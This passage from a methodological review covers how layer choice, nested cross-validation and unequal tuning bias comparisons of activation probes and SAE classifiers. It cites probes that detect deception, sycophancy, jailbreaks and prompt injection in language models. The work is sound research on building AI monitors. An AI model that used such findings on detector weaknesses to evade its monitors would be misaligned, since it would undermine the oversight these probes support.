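For comparison, an accuracy of 0.75 measured on 800 independent examples, the size of their tasks, has a standard error of 0.015. With 12 equally good independent layers, the highest measured accuracy would therefore be about 0.025 too high. The measured gaps are smaller, as expected for correlated layers. They also include any loss from choosing a layer that is actually worse, so the overstatement alone is probably even smaller.

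### What each selection rule favours

Researchers who choose a layer without the test data still have to decide which methods' performance to base the choice on. The five main rules for doing this can produce different rankings of the methods.

| Rule | What it favours |
|---|---|
| One fixed layer for everything | Methods that happen to work well at that depth |
| The best layer for one reference method | The reference method and others that resemble it |
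| Each method's own best layer on validation data | Methods that are excellent at some layers and poor at others |
| A separate layer for each concept | Methods that need a concept to show up in one or a few features |
| All layers combined | Trained probes, which can learn how much weight each layer deserves |

A fixed layer avoids selection bias if researchers choose it before they have any results, but the choice can still determine the ranking by accident. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tests several entropy-based methods, which use a measure of uncertainty to detect jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Its main results all use a layer about 69 percent of the way through the model. In one set of results, the detector labelled "mid-ends" beats the one labelled ρ at that layer, by 0.789 to 0.761. At 56 percent depth the order reverses, with ρ scoring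 0.822 and "mid-ends" 0.640.

A more systematic approach is to choose the layer with one reference method and use it for every method. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) did this to compare five probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their reference method was a mass-mean probe, another name for DiffMean, which they evaluated at all 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data. Cross-validation means splitting the data into folds, training on all but one, scoring the remaining one, and repeating until every fold has been scored. They then used the earliest layer with the highest AUROC for all five probes. This was layer 12 for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and layer 20 for high-stakes situations.

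The layer search used only training data, so it can't inflate the test scores. It can still favour DiffMean, and the researchers acknowledge a mild bias towards it. That bias can't explain why logistic regression beat DiffMean by 0.774 to 0.737 on unfamiliar high-stakes conversations when both averaged over tokens, because the layer was chosen for DiffMean. DiffMean's win on sycophancy, with a score of 0.879, is slightly more suspect. But the winning version used only the last token, whereas the layer search averaged over tokens, so the search didn't favour it as directly.

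*TRACE* (2026) introduces a method for detecting and reducing harmful output, and uses a linear probe as the reference. It chooses one layer per model by the probe's accuracy on training responses, and uses the same layer for DiffMean and another method, Kelp. The search excludes the last four layers because TRACE must predict activations four layers ahead. If DiffMean or Kelp worked best near the end of the model, the comparison would not show it.

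The reference method can also affect a comparison when it is used to shortlist layers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect five types of false statements, including empirical, logical and ethical ones. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, they first ran logistic regression at every fifth layer and kept the five best layers. They then compared logistic regression on those layers with DiffMean and linear discriminant analysis, a related method that accounts for the spread of the activations. They chose logistic regression at layer 33, but they would not have detected a DiffMean peak outside the shortlist.

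Ying and colleagues based these choices on how well probes trained on one type of statement transferred to the others, then reported the same transfer scores as results. The scores are therefore slightly too high, probably by less than 0.01, because most types have about 600 true and 600 false statements, which gives a standard error of only 0.0065 at an AUROC of 0.95. This bias also can't explain the paper's main negative finding, that the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, because those examples weren't used to choose the layer.

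Letting each method use the layer where it performs best on validation data removes the reference method's advantage. Till proposed this in the dispute over layer 20. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), the choice of layer hardly matters for three model families, because performance is even across depth, but it matters a lot for Qwen2.5. There, detectors that project activations onto a direction drop below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20, while another detector stays above 0.95. At layer 22, which validation data selected for one version of the model, projection reaches 0.975. A researcher who fixed a middle layer would therefore report a gap of more than 0.15, although the other detector could lead by at most 0.025 at layer 22, since scores cannot exceed 1.

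Also choosing a layer for each concept makes sense if concepts form at different depths, but it requires more validation data. Suppose two layers have true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.88 for a concept, and the validation set is the size of an AxBench test set. If the two layers' errors are independent, the better layer scores higher on the validation set only about 64 percent of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, this rises to about 88 percent, because shared errors cancel in the comparison. Choosing among 32 layers is harder. When the validation set is small, a sensible compromise is to use a common default layer unless another is clearly better.

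The last option is to use every layer. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) compares probes on the middle layer, the last layer and all layers joined into one vector. On each of the six models, the joined version scores 0.024 to 0.033 higher than the better single layer. Neither single layer was chosen by a search, so part of that lead might disappear against a well-chosen layer.

Joining layers doesn't always help. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, joined three adjacent layers of Qwen3-8B, and the average AUROC of their linear probes fell from 0.964 to 0.956. Adjacent layers contain much of the same information, so joining them gives a probe more weights to learn but little new information. Joining all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B would give a probe 150,528 numbers per token. The penalty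 in logistic regression can limit overfitting, but DiffMean has no such penalty, and layers with larger activations would dominate its score unless the researchers rescaled them first.

### Nested cross-validation

Ordinary cross-validation can choose a layer, but the winning layer's cross-validated score is too high for the reason given above. Nested cross-validation solves this by choosing the layer in an inner loop and testing the result in an outer loop, on data the inner loop never used.

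For one method and one concept, it works as follows:

1. Put related examples into groups.
2. Divide the groups into outer folds, keeping each group whole.
3. Set one outer fold aside as the test fold.
4. Divide the remaining groups into inner folds. For each candidate layer, run ordinary cross-validation on these inner folds and average the AUROCs.
5. Choose the layer with the highest average, using a rule for near-ties that was fixed in advance.
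6. Train the detector again at that layer on everything outside the test fold, and score the test fold once.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for each outer fold, and average the test scores.

To choose one layer for many concepts, researchers average over them in step 5. Any other step that is fitted to the data, such as rescaling the activations or selecting features for an SAE probe, has to happen separately within each training set.

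The groups in step 1 matter because if a text is in the training set and its paraphrase is in the test fold, a detector can do well by recognising the text rather than the concept. Both members of a contrasting pair should be in the same group, as should translations, paraphrases and answers to the same question. Bajwa and Poesio kept pairs together, and Acharya and colleagues grouped their examples by word.

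In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give a medical example in which researchers have 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people. If the researchers want to make predictions about new people, they have 30 independent units, not 600. If the groups are wrong, running more folds or repeating the split only gives a more stable estimate of performance on an easier task.

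Nested cross-validation also needs many training runs. With $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $m$ candidate layers, the number is

$$K_o \,(K_i\, m + 1).$$

Five outer folds, three inner folds and 42 layers require 635 runs per method and concept, or 317,500 runs per method for 500 concepts. Researchers can limit the computation by computing the activations once and storing them, so that each run trains only a small classifier. If there is plenty of data, a single split into training, validation and test sets is enough.

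*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested a probe that predicts, before Qwen3-4B writes any code, whether the code will pass its tests. The study used 444 programming tasks, with 50 random splits in place of outer folds. Within each split, five-fold cross-validation chose among eight layers and five penalty strengths. It selected layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in eight, and each of the other five layers in two to four. The average test AUROC was 0.881.

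The score therefore measures the whole procedure of searching and then training, not layer 30. The frequent changes of layer were harmless because the layers' average validation scores were close, between 0.873 and 0.878 in a separate comparison. If the layers had differed more, such frequent changes would have suggested that there was too little validation data.

Nested cross-validation only measures the bias from choices made in the inner loop. Cho and colleagues compared nested with ordinary cross-validation and concluded that selection did not inflate their results. The ordinary score was 0.005 higher than the nested score for Qwen2-7B and 0.026 lower for GPT-2-Large. They write in the main text that the inner loop selected both the layer and the number of dimensions to which they reduced the activations. But the protocol in their appendix lists only the number of dimensions as searched,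 so the layer was probably fixed.

The ordinary version in this check also did no searching, because it always used eight dimensions, which explains how its score could be lower. In a separate comparison, GPT-2-Large scored 0.769 with five dimensions and 0.741 with eight, so the nested version could gain by choosing fewer. The figures of +0.005 and −0.026 compare a fixed setting with a tuned one, so they provide little evidence about selection bias over layers. Both are also smaller than the variation between folds, about 0.04 to 0.05.

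Choosing the best layer on the test data probably didn't inflate Cho and colleagues' results much. They had about 800 correct and 800 incorrect answers, which gives a standard error of about 0.006 at Qwen2-7B's AUROC of 0.94. Even if the errors at its 28 layers were independent, the best layer's AUROC would be only about 0.012 too high. The check kept answers to the same question together in the outer folds but not in the inner ones. This could make the inner loop choose a worse setting, but it would not inflate the outer score.

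### When the validation data differ from deployment

Nested cross-validation gives a fair estimate of how well a detector performs on new texts from the same source. Many detectors have to work on texts from other sources, where the best layer may be different. Choosing a layer with validation data from the original source can then lead to a poor choice, even if the test data weren't used.

Validation scores close to 1 are an early warning that the validation data is too easy for choosing a layer. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, DiffMean scored at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, but on two unfamiliar deception datasets taken together, the best of the five probes scored only 0.722. Differences of a few thousandths between layers on the validation data are unlikely to show which layer will score highest on the unfamiliar datasets.

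In such cases the rule for near-ties effectively determines the layer. Bajwa and Poesio took the earliest layer with the top score, which was layer 12. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, took the layer closest to the middle of the model among those scoring within 0.005 of the best. Applied to Bajwa and Poesio's deception scores, this rule would have given layer 16.

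Kale and Vishwanath trained probes to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. They chose a layer for each probe using 20 percent of its training tasks, where most layers scored close to 1, and then tested the probes in applications absent from the training data. They acknowledge that their middle-layer rule doesn't give the best layer for every model, which is unsurprising when the validation scores are nearly equal across layers.

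Dong and colleagues studied the same kind of attack, but they trained a probe at every layer and reported the one with the highest AUROC on the test set, whose applications, attacks and agent instructions were all new. They say that this figure describes the strongest signal in the model and is not the score of a layer-selection procedure. For practical use, they recommend choosing the layer on a separate labelled calibration set. Their figures show whether the information is present somewhere in the model, but are too high to use as forecasts of how a deployed probe would perform.

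The results also show why training scores are a poor guide for choosing a layer. At one token position in Qwen3.5-9B, the training AUROC averaged 0.982 over all layers and peaked at layer 6. On the new test set, the average was 0.718, but the best layer, layer 2, reached 0.926. In Qwen3-8B, the test average was 0.948 and the best layer reached 0.976, so the choice of layer mattered much less.

Choosing a layer is even less reliable when the validation sample is small. *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the layer that best predicts whether a request to double-check will change a model's answer. In a pilot with 100 examples, layer 30 had the highest AUROC, at 0.675, while layer 23 had 0.643. On 489 examples, layer 30 fell to 0.298 and layer 23 rose to 0.796. In the full evaluation, layer 23 scored between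 0.60 and 0.67.

Chance is unlikely to be the only cause. If half of the 100 pilot examples were positive, the standard error was about 0.054, and layer 30's score fell by seven times that amount. The two samples probably also differed systematically, in which case a larger pilot of the same kind might have led to the same wrong layer.

The best remedy is to choose validation data that differs from the training data in the same way the deployment data will. Baygin and colleagues recommend first deciding what will be new in deployment, then splitting the data accordingly. If the application will be new, each group in the nested procedure should be a whole application. For example, the prompt-injection benchmark has four applications, so researchers could train on banking, choose the layer on Slack, and test on travel and office work.

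Ying and colleagues' layer search is close to this, because it scored layers higher when probes transferred from one type of statement to another. They would have needed to leave some types out of the search to get a fair transfer score as well. The main limit is the number of groups, because thousands of examples from one validation application still count as one independent unit. A layer that does well on that application may not do well on the next.

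## How unequal tuning changes the order of methods

Tuning settings other than the layer, such as a probe's penalty strength or a prompt's wording, also usually raises a method's score. If researchers tune some methods more than others, the ranking partly reflects that difference in effort.

### The search behind each AxBench score

Wu and colleagues tuned each trainable method separately. Their appendix lists the values they considered for each setting and the one they chose. Multiplying the number of values for each setting gives the size of each method's grid, shown here for the 2B model.

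| Method | Values in the grid | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 3 batch sizes, 4 learning rates, 4 weight decays, 4 numbers of epochs | 192 |
| ReFT-r1 | 3 batch sizes, 4 learning rates, 2 values for each of 2 sparsity settings, 4 numbers of epochs | 192 |
| Supervised steering vector | 3 batch sizes, 4 learning rates, 4 numbers of epochs | 48 |
| Bag of words | 2 penalties, 6 penalty strengths, 2 solvers | 24 |
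| DiffMean, LAT, PCA, SAE feature chosen by its description | No grid | None |

Batch size is the number of examples used in each update of the weights, the learning rate controls how large the update is, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. Weight decay penalises large weights, much like $\lambda$ in the probe's formula.

These are grid sizes, and Wu and colleagues don't state how many of the combinations they ran. For bag of words, they could probably run at most 18 of the 24, because the solver names match those in the scikit-learn library, where the lbfgs solver doesn't accept one of the two penalties.

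A large grid can still miss the best setting. For the 2B probe, Wu and colleagues chose the largest batch size, learning rate and number of epochs in the grid, so even larger values might have worked better. For the 9B probe, they tried learning rates up to 0.1, twenty times the 2B maximum, and chose 0.001, well inside the range. For ReFT-r1, they chose three epochs on both models, the smallest number in the grid, so fewer might have worked better.

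In the AxBench table, the probe trails DiffMean by about 0.002 on average over the four sites, so an improvement of 0.005 at both 2B sites would put it first. Tuning can't explain DiffMean's lead, because DiffMean has no settings to tune. Unequal tuning, if it had any effect, helped the methods closest to it.

A search would probably not have helped PCA or LAT much. Wu and colleagues computed each method from the positive examples alone and from all examples, and found no significant difference. Choosing the plain SAE feature with the training labels, however, raises its average from 0.695 to 0.917.

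The tuning appendix does not list prompting. GPT-4o mini graded the texts the same way it graded steered outputs. While developing that judge, Wu and colleagues found that asking for an explanation before the grade worked much better than asking for the grade alone. So they did some tuning of the prompt, but they did it by hand, for judging steered outputs, and in an unknown number of trials.

GPT-4o mini gives only three possible grades, and the resulting ties probably lower prompting's AUROC. Suppose its grades on a fine scale followed bell curves of equal width for positives and negatives, with an AUROC of 0.95. Dividing that scale into three grades, even at the two best cutoffs, would lower the AUROC to about 0.92. Prompting trails DiffMean by only 0.013, so a finer scale alone might reverse their order, if the model can use one consistently.

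### Tuning on ten concepts

Wu and colleagues chose the settings by detection AUROC on a dataset of ten concepts for each site. The ten concepts overlap with the 500 in the final test, so on up to ten concepts the tuned methods had an advantage that DiffMean couldn't have.

The overlap itself hardly matters. For one AxBench concept, the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.038, so for an average over ten concepts it is 0.012. If the errors of different settings have a correlation of 0.9, the formula for the best of many layers also gives the overstatement for the best of 192 settings:

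$$2.73 \times 0.012 \times \sqrt{1-0.9} \approx 0.010 .$$

That applies to only ten of the 500 concepts, so it raises the overall average by about 0.0002, a tenth of the gap between DiffMean and the probe. It favours the probe, which still finishes behind DiffMean.

A more serious problem is that ten concepts are too few to identify the best setting. Under the same assumptions, a setting that is truly better than another by 0.005 scores higher on the tuning set about 82 percent of the time. With 192 candidates, there are many chances for a slightly worse setting to score highest. The resulting loss affects the methods with many settings but not DiffMean.

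The ten concepts are also an unbalanced sample of the 500. At layer 20 of the 9B model, seven are about text, three are about code and none are about mathematics, which makes up 7.6 percent of the full list. At layer 10 of the 2B model, half are about text, compared with 66.4 percent of the full list. A setting that suits code could score better in tuning than over all 500 concepts.

It is also unclear whether Wu and colleagues tuned the two layers in each model separately. Each layer has its own ten concepts, but the paper lists one set of chosen values per model. The example commands in their software repository refer to a configuration folder for layer 10 of the 2B model, so the software can store separate settings for each layer. If they used the same values at both layers of the 9B model, those values may have suited layer 20 better than layer 31, where ReFT-r1 scores 0.097 lower. Repeating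 the ReFT-r1 search on the ten layer 31 concepts would test this and take at most 1,920 short training runs.

### How pooling changed the verdict on SAE probes

AxBench searched more settings for some methods than for others. In the debate over SAE probes, researchers created a different imbalance by improving one side before comparing the two and improving the other only later.

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team reported that classifiers trained on SAE features had a slight advantage in telling harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic datasets and one called "human". They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

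The result depended on how feature activations were pooled across tokens. On the synthetic data, the SAE classifiers matched or slightly outperformed those on raw activations when Bricken and colleagues took each feature's maximum over all tokens in the prompt. On the "human" dataset, using only the last token worked better. They suggested that the maximum might overfit to synthetic data because it gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active features per prompt.

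They also took the maximum of each component of the raw activations over all tokens. This rule suits features much better than raw activations. A feature is zero for most tokens, so its maximum is the strongest sign of the concept anywhere in the text. A single component of a raw activation usually has no such meaning, and the maxima of different components can come from different tokens.

For example, suppose a concept's direction is (1, −1) and a text has two tokens with activations (3, −2) and (−1, 4). The tokens score 5 and −5, so the first clearly contains the concept. Taking the maximum of each component gives (3, 4), which matches neither token's activation. It scores −1, so pooling has removed the evidence for the concept.

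Bricken and colleagues also included extra biology text when training the SAE, but made no equivalent improvement on the other side. The extra text raised the scores of the SAE classifiers on every dataset except "human".

Kantamneni and colleagues then repeated the comparison on many datasets, using SAE probes with 128 features. The SAE win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent when the SAE probes took each feature's maximum over all tokens while the baseline still used only the last token. A researcher who stopped at this result could have reported that pooling makes SAE probes a useful addition.

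Kantamneni and colleagues went on to build a pooled baseline that suits raw activations. With $x_t$ for the activation of token $t$, its score for a text is

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}} .$$

The vector $v$ scores each token, as in an ordinary linear probe, and $q$ determines the token's weight. Both are learned during training. If $q$ is zero, every token gets the same weight and the result is a plain average. A large $q$ can put nearly all the weight on one token. Kantamneni and colleagues call this an attention-pooled probe because the weighting resembles the attention mechanism inside a language model.

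They then let each side choose between its last-token and pooled versions using validation data. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7 percent.

The fall from 19.6 to 8.7 percent is a net change of only five datasets. The paper's text gives the number of datasets as 60, but its results table lists 46, and the three rates match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Counting wins in the table gives the same numbers if a win requires a margin of more than 0.005 AUROC.

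The averages below, calculated from the table, allow a comparison of scores that the win rates leave out. The three individual tasks are recognising hate speech, judging whether a place in New York is in Manhattan, and judging whether one sentence neither follows from another nor contradicts it. The SAE rows use a dictionary with about 408 active features per token.

| Detector | Hate speech | Manhattan | Neutral sentence pair | Average of 46 |
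|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, last token | 0.722 | 0.780 | 0.856 | 0.934 |
| SAE probe, last token | 0.674 | 0.745 | 0.807 | 0.919 |
| SAE probe, maximum over tokens | 0.788 | 0.805 | 0.742 | 0.924 |
| Raw activations, attention-pooled | 0.812 | 0.872 | 0.844 | 0.940 |

For hate speech and Manhattan, the SAE probe goes from last place to first when it gets pooling, then drops to second once the baseline is pooled too. On average, the pooled SAE probe never overtakes even the last-token baseline. Its win rate rose so much because pooling helps a lot on some tasks and hurts on others. Signs of hate speech, for example, can appear anywhere in a text, so the last token may miss them. Judging a pair of sentences requires combining information from both. The model may have done this by the last token, and taking each feature's maximum separately can lose that information.

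The order of the improvements also affected how the results appeared. If Kantamneni and colleagues had first added attention pooling to the baseline, the last-token SAE probes would have won on 1 of the 46 datasets, or 2.2 percent, by the same margin rule. Pooling the SAE features would then have raised this to 8.7 percent. The final comparison would have been the same, but readers would have seen the SAE win rate quadruple instead of seeing an apparent advantage collapse.

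The final comparison was not fully equal either. Bricken and colleagues had suggested trying attention-based pooling for both features and raw activations, but Kantamneni and colleagues used it only for raw activations and kept the fixed maximum rule for the SAE probes. An SAE probe that learned which tokens to use might win on some of the datasets that the SAE probes lost.

In the methods section of AxBench, Wu and colleagues say they pool token scores by taking the maximum for each text, but in the results section they say they take the average. They chose each SAE-A feature by its maximum over tokens. If they then tested it with an average, SAE-A was at a disadvantage that some of the other methods didn't share.

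### Effort on each side of the 113-dataset study

Kantamneni and colleagues tried about as many settings for the baselines as for the SAE probes, although the baselines included five kinds of classifier and the SAE side used only logistic regression. They tried ten settings for each baseline classifier, which makes 50. On the SAE side, the main experiments combined three dictionaries with two numbers of features, and each of these six probes had ten penalty strengths, which makes 60.

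The extra classifiers probably added little, because logistic regression was most often the best baseline. Logistic regression also beat SAE probes on average in a direct comparison. Giving SAE features to a decision tree or a neural network might still help, but the study didn't test that.

Kantamneni and colleagues also left some possible improvements to the SAE probes untested. With one dictionary of about 131,000 features, performance increased on almost every dataset as the probes used more features, up to the maximum of 512 they tried, but the main experiments stopped at 128. They also chose the layer where the baselines did best, which may have lowered the SAE probes' performance further. Newer SAE designs seem unlikely to change the results much, since in a comparison of eight designs on Gemma-2-2B, the more recent ones did slightly better but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

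Kantamneni and colleagues made one choice that favoured SAEs. They trained probes on all the available dictionaries, compared their average AUROC on the test sets, and used the results to choose the dictionaries and numbers of features for the rest of the study. They admit in an appendix that this was "a slight leakage of test data", but defend it as the kind of rule of thumb they might pass on to a future practitioner.

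The leak was probably tiny. Even if every test set had only the minimum of 100 examples, the standard error of an average over 113 datasets would be about 0.0025 at an AUROC of 0.93. The dictionaries also share many of their errors, and shared errors can't help one dictionary beat another. Because the SAE probes lost despite the leak, removing it would only strengthen the study's main conclusion, but the same leak would be a serious problem in a study that reported a narrow SAE win.

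### Why other studies found SAE classifiers ahead

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached the opposite conclusion with models from the same Gemma 2 family. They tested detection of jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. Their SAE classifiers reached a macro F1 above 0.8 and often beat both a word-count baseline and a probe on raw activations. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the detector finds, and macro F1 averages it over the classes. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the threshold above which the detector predicts a positive.

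Their preferred method differs from the SAE probes above in three ways. They sum each feature's activations over all tokens, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues take the maximum. They then binarise the total, setting it to 1 if it exceeds 1 and to 0 otherwise. Finally, they give the logistic regression every feature in the dictionary instead of at most 128.

Gallifant and colleagues tuned the SAE features far more than the baseline, a probe on raw activations. They tried SAE features from three layers of each model, with two dictionary sizes, three ways of selecting features at each token, and with or without binarisation, for a total of 36 versions per model. The probe used only the last token. They strengthened this baseline by using its best result for each task, but they never tried pooling activations across tokens.

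Kantamneni and colleagues found that binarisation made the SAE probes worse in their own pooled experiment. This makes binarisation a less likely cause of the disagreement, but their test doesn't replicate the other study, because they binarised each feature's maximum value across tokens rather than its total. Adding up the values preserves weak but repeated signs of a concept that taking the maximum discards. For example, if a feature has a value of 0.3 on each of five tokens, its total of 1.5 becomes a 1, while its maximum of 0.3 becomes a 0.

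The hate speech result suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the SAE's advantage may come from comparing it with a last-token baseline. On that dataset, the pooled SAE probe beat the last-token baseline by 0.066 AUROC, much as SAE classifiers beat last-token probes on the related task of detecting toxic text. But an attention-pooled probe on the raw activations beat the SAE probe by 0.024. The same could happen on Gallifant and colleagues' tasks, but testing this would require running an attention-pooled probe on their data.

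In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that both of the disagreeing studies pool SAE features, so pooling alone can't explain why their results differ. Kantamneni and colleagues show that a better baseline changes the outcome within one study, but attributing the whole difference between the two studies to their baselines would require both to use the same model, data, feature selection and classifier.

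### When only one side gets better

Similar problems arise in steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark for controlling the language of a model's answers. On it, a difference in means scored 84.5 when computed from raw activations and 42.3 when computed from SAE features. But the raw-activation version used layer 20 and the SAE version layer 25, partly because different layers were available. The survey concludes that the selected raw-activation method was better, but that the comparison doesn't show whether the SAE features caused the difference.

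The wording of a prompt can matter even more. In another experiment covered by the survey, the gain on a sentiment task was 37.19 F1 points with one prompt template and 2.96 with another. The first template may have been weaker and so left more room for improvement, although Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the results don't establish this. A researcher who tried only the first template would report more than twelve times the gain of one who tried only the second.

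The steering leaderboard that Wu and colleagues maintain shows how improving one method can reorder a published ranking. On the 9B model, the original SAE method scored 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31, on a scale from 0 to 2, behind DiffMean's 0.322 and 0.158. A 2025 entry by Arad and colleagues, which steers with filtered SAE features, scores 0.546 and 0.470, ahead of DiffMean at both layers. At layer 31 it also beats ReFT-r1, which scores 0.401.

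The leaderboard's averages are harder to compare, because the filtered SAE entry covers only the two 9B sites, while most of the older entries cover all four. The filtered SAE averages 0.508 and ReFT-r1 averages 0.543, but on the same two sites ReFT-r1 averages 0.516. It is also unclear from the leaderboard whether the filtered version covers all 500 concepts. If filtering removed concepts for which no good feature exists, DiffMean and ReFT-r1 should be scored on the shorter list too, but their listed scores are still the ones from the original paper.

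## Giving each method equal tuning effort

Researchers can measure tuning effort in at least four ways: by the number of configurations they try (a configuration is one complete choice of settings), the compute they use, the number of labelled examples they use, or the time they spend. Giving every method the same amount of tuning by one measure usually means giving them different amounts by another.

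### What to make equal

Suppose researchers try 20 configurations of each method on an AxBench concept with 144 labelled training examples, keeping the layer and pooling rule fixed. For a trained probe, they set aside 20 percent of the labels to choose its penalty.

| | DiffMean | Linear probe | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations the method can use | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Texts a language model has to process | 144 | 144 | 2,880 |
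| Labels for fitting the detector | 144 | 115 | 0 |
| Labels for choosing the settings | 0 | 29 | 144 |

DiffMean has nothing to tune, so it uses only one of its 20 configurations. Trying 20 penalty strengths for the probe takes little extra compute, because every attempt uses the same stored activations. Prompting configurations can vary the wording, the worked examples and the judge model, but each new prompt requires running the judge on every text again.

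Giving each method equal compute would create a different imbalance. With enough compute to process 144 texts, a researcher could still try hundreds of penalties for the probe, but could test only one prompt on all the texts or 20 prompts on seven texts each.

Labels are easier to equalise, as long as the count includes both training and validation labels. If every method gets 144 training examples and the tuned methods also get a separate validation set, DiffMean, which isn't tuned, has had fewer labels than the others. A fair comparison gives each method the same 144 labels and allows any split between training and validation. Once the probe's penalty has been chosen, the probe can be retrained on all 144.

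Tuning effort is hardest to measure in researcher time. For example, the usual penalty range for a logistic regression comes from decades of practice that no new study counts. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) examined comparisons between methods in natural language processing and concluded that there may be no simple way to make them fair. Even giving each method the same number of trials doesn't guarantee fairness, because each has its own range of settings and people understand some methods better than others.

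Their paper includes a way to roughly estimate undocumented tuning effort. For BiDAF, a well-known question-answering model, they ran a random search over settings and calculated that matching the published score would take 55 trials on average, or about 18 days on one graphics processor. They suspect that the model's designers reached that score through intuition and extensive tuning, neither of which the BiDAF paper describes.

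### The best-of-n curve

Researchers who can't agree on one budget can show the result for many. Dodge and colleagues proposed a curve of the score that a method can be expected to reach after $n$ random settings. With $V$ for the validation score of one random setting and $V_n^*$ for the highest of $n$ such scores,

$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\big[\,P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\,\big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the chance that all $n$ scores are at most $v$, and the second is the chance that all of them are below $v$. Their difference is the chance that the best score is exactly $v$.

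As an invented example, suppose that a random setting of method A scores 0.90, 0.91 or 0.92, each with a chance of one third, and that method B scores 0.70, 0.88 or 0.96. With two trials, the best score is the lowest of the three values with a chance of 1/9, the middle one with 3/9 and the highest with 5/9. For B that gives

$$\tfrac{1}{9}\times 0.70 + \tfrac{3}{9}\times 0.88 + \tfrac{5}{9}\times 0.96 \approx 0.904 .$$

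| Trials | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.910 | 0.847 |
| 2 | 0.914 | 0.904 |
| 3 | 0.917 | 0.930 |

Method A leads after one or two tuning trials, and method B leads after three. Neither order is correct, so a ranking of methods that need tuning should be reported with the number of trials each method received.

Dodge and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in practice. They gave a word-count logistic regression and a small neural network 50 random trials each on a five-way sentiment task. The regression had higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to 10 trials, and the network had higher expected accuracy for larger budgets. In a separate experiment, they measured the budget in time instead of trials and compared three ways of representing words. The simplest was best for budgets under two hours, a more complex one was best between about six hours and a day, and the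 most complex was best after ten days.

The unit used to measure tuning effort matters in the first experiment too. A regression trial took 1.56 seconds and a network trial took 39 seconds (on different hardware), so one could run 50 regression trials in the time two network trials take. The best of those 50 had an accuracy of 39.8 percent. The network needed about 16 trials, or more than ten minutes, to reach an expected accuracy of 39.5 percent. The regression therefore keeps its lead for much longer when effort is counted in seconds rather than trials.

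According to Dodge and colleagues, if the method with the smaller tuning budget wins, tuning it more wouldn't overturn the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause may be the method, the budget or both. In AxBench, DiffMean had the smaller budget and narrowly beat the tuned probe, so more tuning of DiffMean wouldn't overturn its lead.

#### Estimating the curve

Researchers estimate the probabilities in the formula from the trials they ran. Dodge and colleagues treated the observed scores as if they were the only possible ones. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this makes the curve too low on average, because the calculation can count the same trial more than once. They proposed averaging the best score over all sets of $n$ different trials instead.

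The correction can change which method wins. If each method's three scores in the example are observed trials rather than the full list of possible scores, they form three different pairs. The best scores in A's pairs are 0.91, 0.92 and 0.92, which average 0.917. B's are 0.88, 0.96 and 0.96, which average 0.933, so B now leads after two trials.

An unbiased estimator isn't always better for choosing between models, though. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared three estimators by how often each ranked the wrong model first. The two biased estimators made the fewest mistakes, which hints that low variance matters as well as low bias.

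Any such estimate is unreliable with few trials. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew two samples of 25 trials from the same search over two text classifiers. One sample suggested that the first classifier would overtake the second at some budget, and the other suggested that it never would. They developed confidence bands that contain the whole curve with a stated probability, but these need a lot of data. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025), such bands built from 48 trials were almost uninformative for budgets above eight. Bands that assume a particular shape for the best scores extended beyond 48, but they depend on that assumption. Running 48 trials takes little compute for a probe on stored activations, but prompting requires running the model over the validation set 48 times.

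Lourie and colleagues also found a case where tuning a setting may not have been worth the extra compute. They fine-tuned a language model and compared a search that included the number of training epochs with one that left it at the default of three. After they adjusted for compute, the search that kept the default performed better, though they call the evidence weak.

Part of a curve's rise can also be luck, as it can when researchers pick the best of many layers. If every setting of a detector had a true AUROC of 0.90 and the errors were independent, the best of ten settings would score about 0.96 on a validation set the size of an AxBench test set. To avoid this, researchers can use validation data to pick the best setting from each set of $n$ trials, then plot that setting's score on the test data.

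### Budgets for prompts and probes

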